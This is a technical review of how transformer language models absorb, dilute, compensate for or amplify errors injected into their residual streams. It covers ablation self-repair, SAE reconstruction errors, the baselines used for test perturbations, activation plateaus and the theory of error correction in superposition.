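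*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether a steering effect still needs the injected vector at later layers by subtracting that vector there while keeping every other change it had caused. In all 14 cases, seven each in a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at about blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. So the changes in other directions could not sustain the effect on their own until then. However, if intermediate blocks had already removed half of the vector, for example, subtracting all of it would have pushed the stream the opposite way, which could itself have cancelled some of the effect.

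### Removal, dilution and compensation

An error can appear to fade for three reasons. In removal, later layers respond to the error with changes that point against it and shrink it. In dilution, the residual stream grows while the error stays the same size. In compensation, other components change their outputs in a way that offsets the error's effect on the prediction.

Dilution is easy to mistake for removal. Suppose an error of norm 10 is at right angles to a stream of norm 100, and the stream then grows to 500 while the error stays exactly the same. The cosine between the altered and original streams changes from

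$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+10^2}} \approx 0.995 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{500}{\sqrt{500^2+10^2}} \approx 0.9998 .$$

This would look like recovery on a plot of cosine against depth, even though the model has removed none of the error. The table compares this case with other possible outcomes for the same error by the time the stream reached 500, assuming the error stays at right angles to the stream.

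| | Error norm | Relative norm | Cosine of the streams | Projection on $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At injection, stream norm 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.995 | 10 |
| Dilution only | 10 | 2% | 0.9998 | 10 |
| 80% removed | 2 | 0.4% | 0.99999 | 2 |
| Turned into another direction | 10 | 2% | 0.9998 | 0 |
| Offset by an equal response at right angles | 14.1 | 2.8% | 0.9996 | 10 |

The cosine rises whether the error is diluted, removed or turned, so it can't distinguish these cases. A falling projection rules out pure dilution, but only the error's norm can then distinguish removal from turning.

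The last row shows compensation. If $v$ raises a logit, a response perpendicular to $v$ can lower it by the same amount, because the token's row of $W_U$ can have components along both. The logit then returns to its original value, even though the error in the stream is longer.

Dilution reduces the harm an error can do, sometimes greatly. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B grew from 9.26 to 941.86 through the network. An error of fixed length would end up about a hundred times smaller relative to that mean. But dilution does not correct the error, so the relative error would rise again if the stream later became shorter.

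### Recovery after a rotation

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports one of the strongest recoveries, in ten instruction-tuned models. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted token and found the remaining directions, about four, along which the prompts differed most. At a layer about an eighth of the way through each model, Guda rotated the part of the residual stream that lay in those directions by an average of 101.7°.

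By the second-to-last layer, that part of the stream was 0.19° to 1.72° from its original orientation in the seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, recovered less, with 4.30° remaining. In OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models, 4.70° remained in the 120-billion-parameter version and 1.76° in the 20-billion one, which was close to the worst dense model's result.

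Those figures come from 224 similarly constructed prompts. On a more varied set of 84, which included code, mathematics and several languages, the remaining rotation reached about 30° in the larger GPT-OSS model. The three models in the weaker group are too few to establish that their architecture was the cause.

An angle can fall through dilution as well as removal. Take the rotated part to have length 1. A rotation of 101.7° changes it by $-1.20$ along its original direction and by 0.98 at right angles. If later blocks removed none of this change but lengthened the original part to $C$ in the same direction, the angle would become

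$$\theta = \arctan\frac{0.98}{C - 1.20}.$$

Fivefold growth would leave an angle of about 14°. The original part would have to become 57 times as long to bring the angle down to 1°, and nearly 300 times as long to bring it down to 0.19°. Dilution could therefore explain some of the recovery, but probably not all of it in the best models.

The angle covers only the chosen directions, so it would miss any error that later blocks had moved into the thousands of other directions. Whatever error remained had little immediate effect on the output. The average KL divergence was 0.052, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues measured after rounding the weights of Qwen3-32B to four bits.

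### Self-repair after an ablation

Researchers often test a component's importance by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average output or its output on another prompt. This injects an error equal to the replacement minus the original output. Removing an important component often harms the prediction less than expected, because later components partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, although the model's weights don't change.

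Measuring how later layers compensate for an ablated component requires the component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to a token's logit if all other outputs and the divisor in the final normalization stay fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct effects with the results of ablations in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

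Late MLPs also responded to the ablation. Many had lowered the logit of the most likely token in the original run, and they lowered it less afterwards. The combined response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

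Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on general text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation.

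### How much of self-repair is normalization

Some of this repair happens without any later component responding. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, and the final normalization then divides everything that remains by a smaller number. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, Rushing and Nanda show that

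$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE} .$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and removing it makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The remaining contributions grow from 14.5 to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the damage appears to have been repaired, although no attention head or MLP has changed its output. The shorter stream makes every remaining contribution larger, which is the reverse of dilution.

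How often the normalization's divisor shrinks depends on what replaces a component's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effects, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens when the replacement was the head's output on another text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zeros. Zeros can therefore make a component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding them or keeping the divisor fixed.

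They estimated that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this estimate rough because it covers only the tokens with the largest direct effects and depends on capping extreme values. Later measurements gave smaller shares, but these were shares of the total repair, not of the direct effect. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL, normalization supplied about 14% of the repair (0.14 of 0.97 logits). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

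The choice of output measure probably explains part of the gap. Rushing and Nanda followed a single logit, whereas the later papers followed the difference between the logits of competing answers. Normalization's contribution is proportional to the quantity it rescales, and a logit difference is usually smaller than a single logit. In GPT-2 XL the difference was about 4.6, so rescaling it by a ratio of 1.02 would add about 0.09.

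### A response that exists before the damage

The rest of the repair comes from components whose outputs change. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. One component raises a logit by $x$, and a later one reads its output and lowers the logit by $0.7x$, leaving a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the earlier component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The later component was already offsetting 70% of the signal before the ablation.

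Ahmad and colleagues tested whether this explains self-repair more generally. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false versions of the same statements. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the difference between the answers. The researchers changed these neurons' activations step by step from the value for one version to the value for the other, and at each step measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer.

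Most later components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. If these components were emergency backups, their contributions would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three steps predicted those at two others with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

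The recursion for small errors predicts these straight lines, since the Jacobian is the same whether or not anyone disturbs the model. On this account, self-repair needs no mechanism for detecting damage. But Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that write words related to truth and falsity, and opposing directions may be the majority only in that selection. Rushing and Nanda studied general text and thought a single explanation for self-repair was unlikely.

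A direct test for compensation is to hold later components at their original outputs and repeat the ablation. If the damage grows, those components were compensating. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads by measuring how much more each head's removal mattered once the main heads were gone. Their task gave the model text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and required it to choose "Mary" over "John". Holding the backup heads fixed after removing the main ones sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

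### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of name task to compare six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. In each model, they removed heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss was 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered the entire loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its original value. In the largest, 0.38 logits of the loss remained.

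Much of the difference between the models came from heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the signal weakens, these heads subtract less, which offsets part of the loss. They normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so they could offset less in the largest. The other attention heads also compensated less in the largest model. In a separate test with a direct loss of about 0.8 logits, they offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the first group's effect in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

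Model size can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they used a different task and removed whole attention layers.

The same compensation can hide damage from quantization. When Gupta and colleagues rounded ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M to four bits, using a deliberately poor method, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54. An engineer who tested only this small model could therefore underestimate how much the same damage would reduce a larger model's output.

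## Choosing the direction of a test perturbation

Two perturbations of the same length, added at the same layer, can change a model's output by very different amounts. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturbed activations in many directions and found that the model's sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70. Forecasting the damage from an approximation therefore requires choosing the direction of the test perturbation as carefully as its size.

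### Why noise of the same length has different effects

Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream at the layer of injection. A small error $e$ changes the logits by $Ge$, and the earlier approximation for the KL divergence becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top M e, \qquad M = G^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)G .$$

Isotropic noise is equally likely to point in any direction. If its length is $\varepsilon$ and the stream has $d$ dimensions, the average of $e^\top M e$ is $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(M)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This average weights all directions equally, including those in which real activations hardly vary. Noise with the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled to the same mean squared length, instead gives $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$,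 which gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. The two averages are equal if the model is equally sensitive in all directions or if activations vary equally in all of them.

Suppose that a stream has 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and that 20 of them hold 90% of the activations' variance. Suppose also that an error of a given length raises the KL divergence by 10 units if it lies along one of those 20 dimensions, and by 1 unit if it lies along any of the other 748. Isotropic noise of that length has only 2.6% of its squared length in the 20 dimensions, so it raises the KL divergence by 1.2 units on average. Covariance-matched noise has 90% there and raises it by 9.1. An approximation whose error has half its squared length there raises it by 5.5, which is 4.5 times as much as isotropic noise but only 0.6 times as much as covariance-matched noise.

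The error's angle to the current activation matters too, because normalization discards changes in length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared rotations with changes of length in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At small displacements, rotations raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changes of length did. But at a larger displacement, changes of length did more damage on a test of subject–verb agreement. The results also differed in other architectures.

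Researchers mostly choose from six kinds of direction. In the table, $x$ is the activation they perturb, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either activations from unrelated text or random vectors with the same statistics.

| Direction | Construction | What the response measures |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | Random vector with equal variance in every entry | Average sensitivity over all directions |
| Covariance-matched noise | $x_1 - x_2$, both drawn from a Gaussian fitted to real activations | Sensitivity weighted by how much activations vary |
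| Difference of two real activations | $x_1 - x_2$, both recorded from the model | The same, with any structure that a Gaussian misses |
| Towards another activation | $x_1 - x$ | The effect of replacing the current content |
| SAE feature | One column of the decoder | Sensitivity to one learned direction |
| Reconstruction error | $\hat x - x$ | The damage from that particular approximation |

### The dispute over SAE errors

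In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. The reconstructions raised the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be shorter than the originals, did not account for it. The gap also remained when Gurnee changed only one token, so it did not depend on the SAE's errors reinforcing each other across tokens in a way that independent random errors would not. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to be systematic mistakes that the SAE's training objective did not penalize.

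Gurnee recognized that the comparison might be unfair because it used isotropic noise. After testing whether SAE features influence a four-layer model more than random perturbations do, Jack Lindsey also called isotropic noise "a weak baseline" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Lindsey reasoned that an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so it probably concentrates on the dimensions that matter most to the model.

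Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, partly solved this problem by drawing random activations $x_1$ with the mean and covariance of real ones and moving the original activation $x$ towards them. These directions had much more effect than isotropic ones. But the direction $x_1 - x$ contains $-x$, so moving along it also removes some of the original activation.

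For example, suppose $x$ and $x_1$ are perpendicular and both have length 10. A step of length 10 from $x$ towards $x_1$ reduces the component along $x$ from 10 to 2.9 and adds 7.1 along $x_1$, which rotates the activation by 67.5°. A step of the same length perpendicular to $x$ leaves the component along $x$ at 10 and rotates the activation by 45°.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used $x_1 - x_2$, with both vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussian. The mean cancels in the subtraction, and any component along $x$ also cancels on average. They called this a cov-random mixture. They also tested the difference between two real activations. Their experiments used about 2 million tokens and perturbed every position. At layer 6, the perturbations had lengths of up to 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations.

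Directions that contained $-x$ changed the output more than directions that didn't. Lee and Heimersheim connect this with Lindsey's finding that setting an SAE feature to zero did much more damage than doubling it, although the two changes are equally long and point in opposite directions. The quadratic approximation above gives $e$ and $-e$ the same KL divergence, so Lindsey's changes must have been too large for the approximation to hold.

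Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison. SAE reconstructions still did much more damage than isotropic noise, but generally about as much as covariance-matched noise. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the covariance-matched noise did nearly equal damage across SAEs with very different numbers of active features. At other layers, according to Lee's longer write-up (2024), the reconstructions sometimes did more damage than the covariance-matched noise and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim could not explain this variation.

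The new baseline therefore left Gurnee's measurement intact but removed most of the reason for calling the errors pathological. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappears with this baseline, but this overstates the layer-by-layer results. Heimersheim also became somewhat less confident in the earlier claim that GPT-2 is especially sensitive to directions towards real activations, because real differences had only slightly more effect than covariance-matched noise once neither kind of direction contained $-x$.

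Matching the new baseline may not be enough to show that SAE errors are ordinary. Training an SAE to minimize squared error favors reconstructing high-variance directions first, so its errors should lie more in low-variance directions than covariance-matched noise does. If the model is less sensitive in those directions, the errors should do less damage than this noise. A stricter control would use noise with the same covariance as the errors, to test whether the errors are harmful for any reason beyond the directions in which they usually lie.

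### How sensitive the model is to SAE features

Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed activations along individual SAE features that were inactive in the text. Perturbations along every type of SAE feature they tested had more effect than isotropic noise. Some had more effect than covariance-matched noise and some had less, depending on how the SAE was trained and on its $L_0$, the average number of features active at once.

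Features from SAEs with a lower $L_0$ had more effect. This could mean that sparser SAEs find directions that the model uses more. Lee's longer write-up suggests that these features may have more effect only because they lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. This is plausible because when an SAE can use only a few features at a time, each one must account for more of the activation.

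The experiment included end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim expected end-to-end features to have the most effect, but they had less effect than ordinary SAE features at a similar $L_0$ of about 30. They suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, which would make them more like isotropic noise. The comparison at equal $L_0$ may also be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

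Lee and Heimersheim found another unexpected behavior in the reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs. When they increased the length of these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, so a test at half that length would have missed the rise. The errors of ordinary SAEs followed the curve for covariance-matched noise much more closely.

Tests that use very strong perturbations have the opposite problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that interesting changes in the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet usually required setting a feature to a value outside its observed range. Setting a feature to about 100 times its observed maximum typically made the model produce nonsense. Such experiments can reveal what a feature does, but they are a poor way to estimate the damage from an error of ordinary size.

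### Tests on larger models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim extended the comparison to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation at layer 2 while keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in the stream at the second-to-last layer. As a control, they used the average of 30 differences between randomly paired real activations, which had the activations' covariance but no particular meaning.

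They asked whether a model responds more to a single feature direction than to a mixture of two. For perturbations $v$ and candidate directions $f_i$, they fitted

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, |f_i \cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where $R$ is the response, $F$ is an unspecified function and the weights $w_i$ allow for different sensitivities. With $p = 2$, a mixture is as effective as either direction alone, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. With $p > 2$, a mixture has to be larger to produce the same response.

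In Gemma-2-9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for opposed concepts such as male and female. It was 2.28 for the most active SAE features and 2.21 for directions that an optimizer chose to maximize the later response. Among the three controls, it was 2.03 for both isotropic noise and principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and 2.05 for random differences. The result for contrastive directions also held in the other five models.

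High variance alone therefore doesn't explain the special response to feature directions. The difference is small, though. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a displacement $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as either one alone to have the same effect, which is about 6% longer at $p = 2.42$. Because each direction's sensitivity is divided out, $p$ also can't show whether an SAE feature does more damage than covariance-matched noise of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim tested this directly, but only in GPT-2 small.

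Covariance-matched noise also has limits in larger models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, replaced whole activations with Gaussian ones that had the same mean and covariance. They then tried to tell the real activations from the Gaussian ones by how much the following layers lengthened them. The best scores were 0.965 for a Qwen model, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't invalidate the control, because adding a little Gaussian noise to a real activation is a much milder change than replacing it, but it is a good reason to test differences between real activations as well.

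### What reconstruction errors contain

A random control does not reproduce an error that depends on the activation. Engels and colleagues used a linear map of the original activation to predict SAE errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Linear prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a control should match the error's length on each token instead of using one average length.

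Engels and colleagues tested which part of the error harms performance by adding either the linearly predictable part or the remainder back to the reconstruction. Each part recovered a share of the lost performance roughly proportional to its size, though the predictable part may have recovered slightly more. The remainder is therefore about as harmful for its size as the predictable part, even though SAEs trained on the remainder found features that were less interpretable.

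The share of the error that linear maps can predict depends on the SAE. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left smaller errors in Gemma-2-9B than general-purpose SAEs did, but that linear maps predicted a smaller share of those errors. Errors sampled from one SAE may therefore not represent those of another, even in the same model.

Errors can also contain information that the model needs. In a 2025 experiment, Gemma 2 2B had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the SAE errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers reduced the model's performance to 13% of normal. Restoring about 25 SAE features around layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to 75–85%. The model apparently used information in the earlier errors to compute those later features.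 Random noise could damage the same computation, but it would not show which information the SAE had missed.

### Forecasting the effect of an approximation

To forecast the effect of an approximation, researchers should inject the errors that the approximation itself produces and report a covariance-matched control. These errors are $\hat x - x$ on ordinary text for an SAE, and the source error on clean inputs for a quantized block. Researchers then add each error at full size at the position where it arose and measure the KL divergence. Errors from many layers can interact, so this forecast covers only one layer at a time.

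*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this test to GPT-4, using an SAE with 16 million features. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common metric that compares the damage with that from setting the activation to zero, which makes it look nearly perfect. Among SAEs of different sizes with the same $L_0$, the KL divergence followed a power law in the squared reconstruction error, so one could predict the damage from another SAE in the same family by measuring a few sizes.

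For the control, the researchers estimate $\Sigma$ from many more activations than the stream has dimensions and find a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$. If $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, $Ag$ has covariance $\Sigma$. They rescale $Ag$ at each token to the length of the actual error. When the perturbation lies along a chosen SAE feature, other features make a useful second control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests whether suppressing features stops a model from revealing personal data, samples 20 other features for each one it selects and matches the perturbation's size at every token. The paper raises the concern that isotropic noise might do too much damage because it lies outside the usual range of activations, but in GPT-2 small such noise did too little damage.

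Suppose the actual errors raise the KL divergence by 0.060, covariance-matched noise by 0.050 and isotropic noise by 0.015. The forecast is 0.060, the increase from the actual errors. These errors are 20% more harmful than typical variation of the same length. A forecast from isotropic noise would have been too low by a factor of four.

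## Testing whether small errors are absorbed in stable regions

Several experiments suggest that the activation space of trained models contains stable regions, in which changes barely alter the output, separated by narrow zones in which the output changes fast. Later layers would largely absorb an error that stays inside a stable region, but a slightly larger error that leaves the region could do much more damage. Halving an error could therefore reduce its effect by much more than half, which would not happen if the model responded linearly.

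### The interpolation test

The standard test moves an early activation step by step towards another one. A researcher runs a model on two prompts and records the residual stream at the last token after an early layer, which gives two vectors, $A$ and $B$. They then rerun the first prompt with $A$ replaced by

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each step they measure $d(\alpha)$, the distance between the altered and original streams at a late layer.

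With a linear response, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ would equal $\alpha$, and its graph would be a straight line with a slope of 1. In a model with stable regions, the curve starts out nearly flat, rises sharply and levels off again near $B$. The flat start is called an activation plateau. The steepest slope measures how sharp the boundary is. A slope of 10 means the late activation changes ten times faster there than it would with a linear response.

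In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel ran a version of this test on GPT-2 small, using 10-token passages of web text. They rotated activations after the first block towards random targets, keeping their length fixed, and measured the KL divergence at the output. They started from both real activations and random vectors with the same mean and covariance. The KL divergence rose immediately around random vectors, but around real activations it barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves a vector by 68% of its own length.

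Heimersheim and Mendel cautioned that this might only mean "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The KL divergence also exaggerates how flat such a curve is, so the 40° shouldn't be taken as the size of error a model can absorb.

### Larger models and longer training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the open OLMo and Qwen2 families. They interpolated between 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books and measured the distance after the last layer, before the model computes probabilities. The median curve was sharper in larger models.

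Randomly initialized models gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. The curves became sharper during training, and this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. Interpolating after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump, so the effect isn't limited to the first layer.

Training could sharpen the median curve by making existing boundaries steeper or by creating more regions. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues took a flat slice of activation space through three real activations and coloured each point by the output it produced. Early in training the colours blended smoothly. Later they formed solid patches with sharp edges, and a few patches seemed to split. In the forum discussion of *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, one researcher proposed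 that training both steepens existing boundaries and creates new regions.

Stable regions seem to be much larger than a network's linear regions. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small cells, called polytopes, and crossing between cells switches some neuron on or off. Qwen2 uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of an interpolation. Typically hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates differed, although the output usually jumped only once. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because nobody has measured the size of a stable region.

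Janiak and colleagues also argue that the regions follow differences in meaning. When one prompt ended "the street was very" and the other "the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed abruptly partway from one activation to the other. With "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost constant rate, which they take to mean that the two activations share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

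Their larger sample suggests a simpler explanation. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when the passages were otherwise unrelated, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. After one layer, the vector at the last position still depends heavily on the last token. Many of the boundaries may therefore separate tokens with different likely continuations, and the test provides little evidence about finer distinctions of meaning. Pairs with the same last token also have a shorter path between their activations, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough path.

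### How plateaus form across layers

In a 2025 experiment on the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, researchers traced where the plateaus come from by recording the interpolated run at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. Starting the interpolation earlier had the same effect. When the researchers held the number of intervening layers fixed, both early and late layers sharpened the curve, but early layers did so more.

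They then fixed the attention output of every block at its average over the whole interpolation, so that only the MLPs could respond. The curves barely changed, but the plateaus disappeared when they fixed the MLP outputs instead. The norm of each MLP's Jacobian also peaked at the boundary.

A made-up example shows how mild effects can build up in this way. Let $x$ be the position between two activations, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and let every layer change it to

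$$x - 0.2\,x(1-x)(1-2x).$$

Each layer shrinks a small error by 20% near either end and enlarges one by 10% at the midpoint. After 20 layers, a point that started at 0.3 has moved to 0.02, while points that started at 0.45 and 0.55 have moved to 0.21 and 0.79. The stack has a sharp boundary even though no single layer does. The stack's gain is well below 1 for some errors and well above 1 for others of the same size.

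### Activations assembled from SAE features

If an activation is just a sum of features, a new sum of features should have a plateau around it too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this by building activations from SAE features in GPT-2 small. One method replaced each active feature in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. A second method also reproduced the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

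They first moved real activations towards these synthetic ones in steps of length 0.5. On average, the output changed fastest at step 41 when the target was a real activation and at step 52 when it was a random vector. It changed fastest at step 43 for targets made with the careful recipe, close to the result for real activations, and at step 50 for targets made with the simpler recipe.

Giglemiani and colleagues moved each starting point towards a random vector and noted when the late-layer distance passed a threshold of 20. Real activations stayed below the threshold longest. Synthetic activations from the careful recipe reached it about as early as random starting points did, and those from the simpler recipe reached it earliest.

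SAE reconstructions of real activations did keep their plateaus, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't explain the difference. The synthetic activations lacked a combination of features that the model would produce. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around real activations with a couple of SAE features added or removed. Replacing every feature is a much harsher test, but its failure suggests either that a plateau depends on which features occur together or that SAE features are not quite the units the model uses.

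### The error-correction hypothesis

Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for plateaus because of superposition, the theory that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$. If $s$ features are active at strength 1, reading off any other feature picks up interference of about $\sqrt{s/d}$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, the interference is about 0.16, or a sixth of a feature's full strength.

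This may not matter if the network only has to store the features and read them once, but using them in further calculations is harder. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs layers with far more outputs than neurons, where each output indicates whether a particular pair of features are both active. Each layer passes on the interference it receives and adds its own, so the error could grow exponentially over many layers.

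Their solution is to put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. Its inputs are features that should be 0 or 1 but are slightly off, and it returns the same features with less interference. A simple function of this kind is

$$f(x) = 2\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34)\big].$$

The function turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, which removes both errors. Between ¼ and ¾, it doubles errors. A network full of such functions would have plateaus around its normal activations and steep boundaries between them.

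Correction works only if the incoming error is small enough, which limits how many features the network can handle. As *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) restates the result, a correction layer for $F$ features tolerates an error of about $d^{1/4}/(F^{1/2}s^{1/4})$, up to logarithmic factors. The preceding layer produces interference of about $d^{-1/2}$ when $s$ is fixed, so

$$d^{-1/2} \lesssim \frac{d^{1/4}}{F^{1/2}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F \lesssim d^{3/2}.$$

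For 4,096 dimensions this is about 262,000 features, though the omitted factors could change the number considerably.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* follows the noise through many layers, correcting an earlier post whose error calculation was wrong. It packs $T$ small networks of width $d$ into one network of width $D$, of which only $z$ are active on a given input. Without noise suppression, each layer would multiply the error by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$. This is above 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, which is the only case where superposition is needed. With suppression, the error in an active network at layer $\ell$ is about

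$$\sqrt{(\ell-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}} .$$

Suppose 10,000 networks of width 4 share layers of 10,000 neurons, and two of the networks are active. The error would double at every layer without suppression, growing 512-fold over nine layers. Suppression would keep it to about 0.06 at layer 2 and 0.17 at layer 10, compared with a signal of about 1.

So even in this construction, suppression only slows error growth from exponential to the square-root rate of errors that add in unrelated directions. Neurons that serve only inactive networks stay off, which removes the noise there, but an active network must let its signal through, and noise passes through with it.

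These constructions are much simpler than a language model. They have no attention, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* leaves out the residual stream for simplicity. Hänni and colleagues consider only features that are on or off. It is also unclear whether networks learn to compute this way in training. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) re-examines a small trained network in which 50 neurons seemed to compute functions of 100 features, and concludes that the network is probably not computing in superposition. Noise may also be avoidable. *Block structured computation in superposition* gives a construction meant to leave none in the intermediate layers, though its tests cover only one layer.

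### A more specific prediction

Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 "weak evidence" for error correction, because a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons. The hypothesis also makes the more specific prediction that a network that corrects errors should be insensitive to a disturbance spread thinly over many features but sensitive to one of the same size concentrated in a single feature.

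Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed their exponent $p$ to test this. At $p = 2$, mixtures are as effective as single directions, and the response is a quadratic form. A quadratic form has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the stream has dimensions, so it cannot favour a larger number of features over their mixtures. Feature-specific correction therefore requires $p > 2$. The values for feature directions in Gemma-2-9B, 2.2 to 2.4, are only slightly above 2.

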